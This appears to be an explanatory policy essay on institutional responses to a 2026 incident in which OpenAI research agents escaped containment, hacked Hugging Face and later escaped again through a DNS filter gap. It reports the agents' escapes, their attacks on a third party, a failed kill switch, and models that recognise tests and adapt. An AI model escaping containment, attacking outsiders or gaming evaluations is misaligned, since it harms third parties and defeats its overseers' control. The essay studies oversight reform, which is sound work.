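The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why only some disasters lead to new laws. In *After Disaster* (1997), he used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. The timing matters because people who benefit from the existing policy have no chance to play down the problem before everyone else hears about it.

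Birkland found that disasters draw attention to a problem, but that new policy usually also requires an organised group with a solution. American engineers and seismologists had long pressed for safer buildings and more research, so they could use each earthquake to promote their plans. No comparable group was pressing for hurricane policy, and Congress responded to hurricanes mostly with relief money.

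The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about oil-spill bills since the 1970s, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the spill and left stricter state laws in place. Most of its ideas were already familiar, but after the spill few politicians wanted to be seen blocking them.

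The Hugging Face attack was a weaker focusing event. It was sudden and showed that worse was possible, but it injured nobody and produced no pictures like those of oil-covered seabirds. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether the attack would finally lead to AI safety regulation. Congress had passed no such law by early December, but that was less than five months after the attack, which is too soon to conclude that it failed to change policy.

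### Reform after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry moved faster than Congress did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also required better training, clearer control rooms and stronger emergency plans.

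INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies' plants to watch operators at work and grade each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The grades stay confidential, but chief executives hear one another's results, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. INPO also collects reports of faults and tells every plant about the serious ones. This addressed the failure before Three Mile Island, when the warning from the Davis-Besse plant did not reach the operators who needed it.

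Plants became much more reliable. Their output rose from less than 60 per cent of the maximum in 1980 to around 90 per cent in the 2000s, and serious safety events became much rarer. INPO was not the only cause, because the regulator tightened its rules at the same time and competition later gave many owners a stronger reason to avoid shutdowns. INPO's inspections also did not prevent the corrosion that workers found at Davis-Besse in 2002.

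In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that companies cooperated with INPO because they believed another accident at any plant could ruin the whole industry. But peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning report, and the company's top executives left. INPO improved visibility and the ability to judge, but it needed a regulator with the power to close a plant.

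AI companies also have reason to fear a disaster at a competitor. But most electricity companies in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to one another, while an AI company that explains how it contains or trains its models may help a direct rival.

### What OpenAI changed after the attack

In its first large response, OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the company's largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached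 the company's highest category of hacking ability.

OpenAI also closed the gap in its monitoring. By late August, it required AI monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests that involve tools. For models in Astra's class, the requirement also covers all other uses that involve tools. This rule would have covered the July tests.

Staff now have 30 minutes to dismiss a severe alert or pause the activity behind it. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. According to The Decoder, the agents carried out roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days, or about five a minute. At that pace, they could take about 1,600 actions in five and a half hours but only about 150 in 30 minutes, although one action can be enough to steal a password. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually shut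 systems down without waiting for a person.

On 20 September, another research model escaped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and that OpenAI's "kill switch" failed. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) notes that the upgrades OpenAI had made after July were insufficient.

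People often criticise reforms for addressing only the last accident, and this case supports that criticism. The July agents had escaped through a service for downloading software, so repairing that service did not protect against a fault in the address filter. General measures are more likely to help with the next escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several that the company had introduced by November. Its most advanced training no longer has live internet access, it constantly uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in their own containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. At their average pace in July, the agents would take about three actions in that time, in addition to any they took before someone gave the order.

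OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. This documentation is meant to lead to safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. For now, OpenAI writes its own rules, judges whether it has met them and can relax them.

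### Action by states and proposals in Congress

State attorneys general responded before any federal regulator took public action. Fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they went beyond asking the company to preserve documents. They told it to stop this type of hacking test until it could show that it could run them safely, and to protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activity. A long halt would have a drawback, because these tests help show which safeguards a model needs.

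Alabama then issued a subpoena as part of an investigation into whether OpenAI broke consumer protection laws, including the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that the subpoena cites one state statute and no federal law. It is uncertain how well a consumer statute applies to an attack on another company during an internal test.

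Alabama also asked for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The answer could show who noticed the early warnings and what managers did about them. But the request could also discourage the reports that the 15 states wanted to protect, because some employees may hesitate to raise a concern if they expect a state investigator to see their names.

Other states followed. California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). It sued OpenAI in November (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Delaware issued a subpoena a year after approving OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI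 following Hugging Face hack*).

Three major proposals are before Congress, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the news site Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so their sponsors have avoided one of the disputes that delayed the oil-spill bills.

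Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would probably not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release the research model responsible for most of it.

The SAFE AI Act fits the incident better. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties such as Hugging Face. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But it is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028, two years after the attack.

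| Measure | Main parts of the gap | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Power to act in time | Two completed, both voluntary |
| Wider monitoring at OpenAI | Visibility | In use, under the company's own rules |
| 30-minute rule and central halt system | Power to act in time | In use, under the company's own rules |
| State subpoenas | Visibility | Investigations under way |
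| California's lawsuit | Legal reach | Filed in November |
| FRONTIER Act | Ability to judge, power to act | Proposal |
| MONITOR Act | Legal reach, ability to judge and power to act, mainly at release | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | All four | Discussion draft |

A new regulator would also need money. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) puts the budget of the government's existing AI testing centre at about $10 million a year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends $2.1 billion a year overseeing drugs. Kornbluh campaigns for stronger regulation, and AI may not need a regulator as large as the FDA, but $10 million a year would not pay for many evaluators inside several companies at once.

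### Learning from near misses

Aviation has long had a way to learn from mistakes that did no harm. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

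The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

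A similar scheme for AI could have circulated the warning signs that an OpenAI team saw in late May. The agents had not yet harmed any outsiders, so a law requiring reports only of serious harm would not have applied. The scheme would need an organisation that employees trusted and that could not fine or prosecute their company.

Such reports are valuable for their detail rather than their number, because one clear account of how an agent escaped could lead five companies to check for the same weakness.

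### Independent investigation

After a crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates the cause but cannot fine anyone or write regulations. The law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Investigators can therefore concentrate on why an accident happened and leave courts to decide who should pay. The official investigations of OpenAI began with attorneys general, who look for violations of the law. They can demand documents that METR could only request, but a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to say as little as possible.

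METR wants companies to log every case in which AI agents act against their users' intentions, and to open the most serious ones to independent investigation. The Decoder describes the access this would require:

- running every model involved, to see whether it repeats the behaviour;
- reading complete records or reconstructing the original conditions;
- interviewing staff;
- searching the training data for similar behaviour.

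Investigators might also retrain a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. They could then test whether a planned repair removes the cause or only prevents a repeat of the same incident. METR and Redwood Research could not do this after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had locked the research model away.

Such an investigation could take weeks or months. METR suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first, which is sensible when other companies may be running the same kind of test. An early account may contain mistakes, as OpenAI's first explanation of its agents' motives did, so investigators should say which findings could change.

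### Exercises that put institutions under stress

A drill can reveal a weakness that nobody would notice in normal operation. OpenAI could send its staff a realistic, unannounced false alert and time how long they take to stop a test. It could also use its kill switch on a running job every month. A drill under realistic conditions might have revealed the fault before the September escape.

Exercises should include outsiders too. A joint exercise before July could have shown OpenAI and Hugging Face that they needed a quick way to compare evidence. Most countries rated by the World Internet Conference lack stable arrangements for cross-border exercises.

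Finding a weakness is much easier than getting someone to repair it. In July 2004, American officials spent five days planning for "Hurricane Pam", an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans and trapped many residents who had no way to leave. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. Officials still had not finished the plans from the exercise, partly because money for follow-up work was late. An exercise needs a list of repairs, each with a deadline and a named person responsible for it.

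### Review dates and automatic triggers

A review date directly counters policy drift by requiring officials to reconsider a rule even if nobody is campaigning to change it. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under EU rules, to reassess at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new connection to other software increases the risk. This second requirement is important because a model can change a great deal in six months.

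Kornbluh proposes a strict default rule that takes effect if officials miss a deadline. Congress used this method for hazardous waste in 1984, when it prohibited companies from burying many kinds of untreated waste after certain dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by then. Companies that wanted to keep using landfills therefore had reason to want the standards on time, and the agency issued the last major set in May 1990, just before the ban would have applied.

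A legislature can remove such a default if it becomes inconvenient, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because the technical standards were late.

Triggers depend on events instead of dates. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if the safeguards were missing. Mehta's scheme, modelled on bank regulation, would go further and tighten some restrictions by formula.

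OpenAI already uses one trigger of this kind. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level must have safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

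The research model behind the July attack had already found and exploited unknown flaws at two companies. In the following days, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts thought the incident showed OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI may have had good technical reasons to classify only Astra. But a group of OpenAI leaders advises on the required safeguards, and senior management can reject its recommendations. An automatic rule is only partly automatic if the company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and which safeguards are enough.

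### Which institutional designs hold up?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six existing forms of governance, from rules on sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments. It rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria, including accountability, the ability to correct a system, and resilience. The FDA's regulation of AI medical devices was rated strained on only one criterion, while voluntary commitments were rated strained on two and failing on the other four.

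Rost also identifies five designs that seem to improve oversight, and the conditions under which each stops working.

| Design | Example | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on change, agreed in advance | FDA rules for AI medical devices | The system can game the limits |
| Public testing tools | Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute | The model recognises the tests and adapts to them |
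| Several levels of authority | EU AI Act, international nuclear inspections | No level can verify the facts better than another |
| Mandatory incident reports | FDA, California's Senate Bill 53 | The company that files the reports is also its own overseer |
| Verification suited to the subject | International nuclear inspections | AI, because inspectors cannot count capabilities as they count centrifuges |

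The FDA's rules are the easiest to adapt. A manufacturer can specify in advance how its device may change after approval, and any other change leads to a new review. The developer of a frontier model might similarly specify which tools the model can use and how long it can run without supervision. The regulator would not have to examine every small update, but the developer would need a new review before connecting the model to a power grid.

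Disclosure works best when a company is keeping useful information to itself. Courts could learn a lot about commercial sentencing software, for example, if its developers had to publish the method. Disclosure helps much less with a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, because an evaluator who has every document may still not know what the model will do in real use.

The power to stop a system is less vulnerable to this problem. A regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a model works, though deciding when to order one still takes judgement.

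Rost's ratings are one person's judgements of six cases, made with a framework that Rost also designed. Some of the youngest and weakest institutions oversee the most capable systems, so the comparison cannot show whether better institutions would cope with those systems. The FDA's good result does not answer that question, because the agency had not authorised any medical device based on generative AI. Rost presents the findings as hypotheses for other researchers to test.

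### Obstacles to reform

Public attention usually fades before officials finish fixing a problem. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which people become alarmed about a problem, learn how expensive the solution would be and gradually lose interest. Institutions created during the period of alarm can outlast it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, founded after the Three Mile Island accident, still inspects nuclear plants more than 45 years later, with staff and a budget that do not depend on public attention.

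A law passed in haste can last for years. In 2009, the EU required websites to obtain users' consent before storing most tracking files, or cookies, on their devices. Websites responded with pop-up banners that many people click away without reading. The European Commission proposed a replacement in 2017 but abandoned it in 2025 because legislators could not agree. AI rules that name a particular test or type of model could become just as hard to replace. A review date guarantees only that legislators will discuss a mistake, so it helps to let a regulator update technical details without a new law.

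Competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it is careful alone. OpenAI acknowledged that its response to the July attack had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Rost argues that when one company weakens its safety standards, the others face pressure to follow. If companies slowed down together, they would share the burden, but competitors that agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, which exists to prevent companies from cooperating in ways that harm customers.

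In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, a November survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

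An exemption is risky because companies could use safety talks to delay a cheaper rival or agree on prices. Sharing a report about an escape method carries much less of this risk than agreeing on a release date. Guidance that separated the two would let companies start reporting near misses before it is settled whether they may agree on release dates.

A legal limit on how fast capabilities grow, like the one the SAFE AI Act would allow, would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors. But it would not bind developers in China, and American companies would probably cite that as a reason to oppose it.
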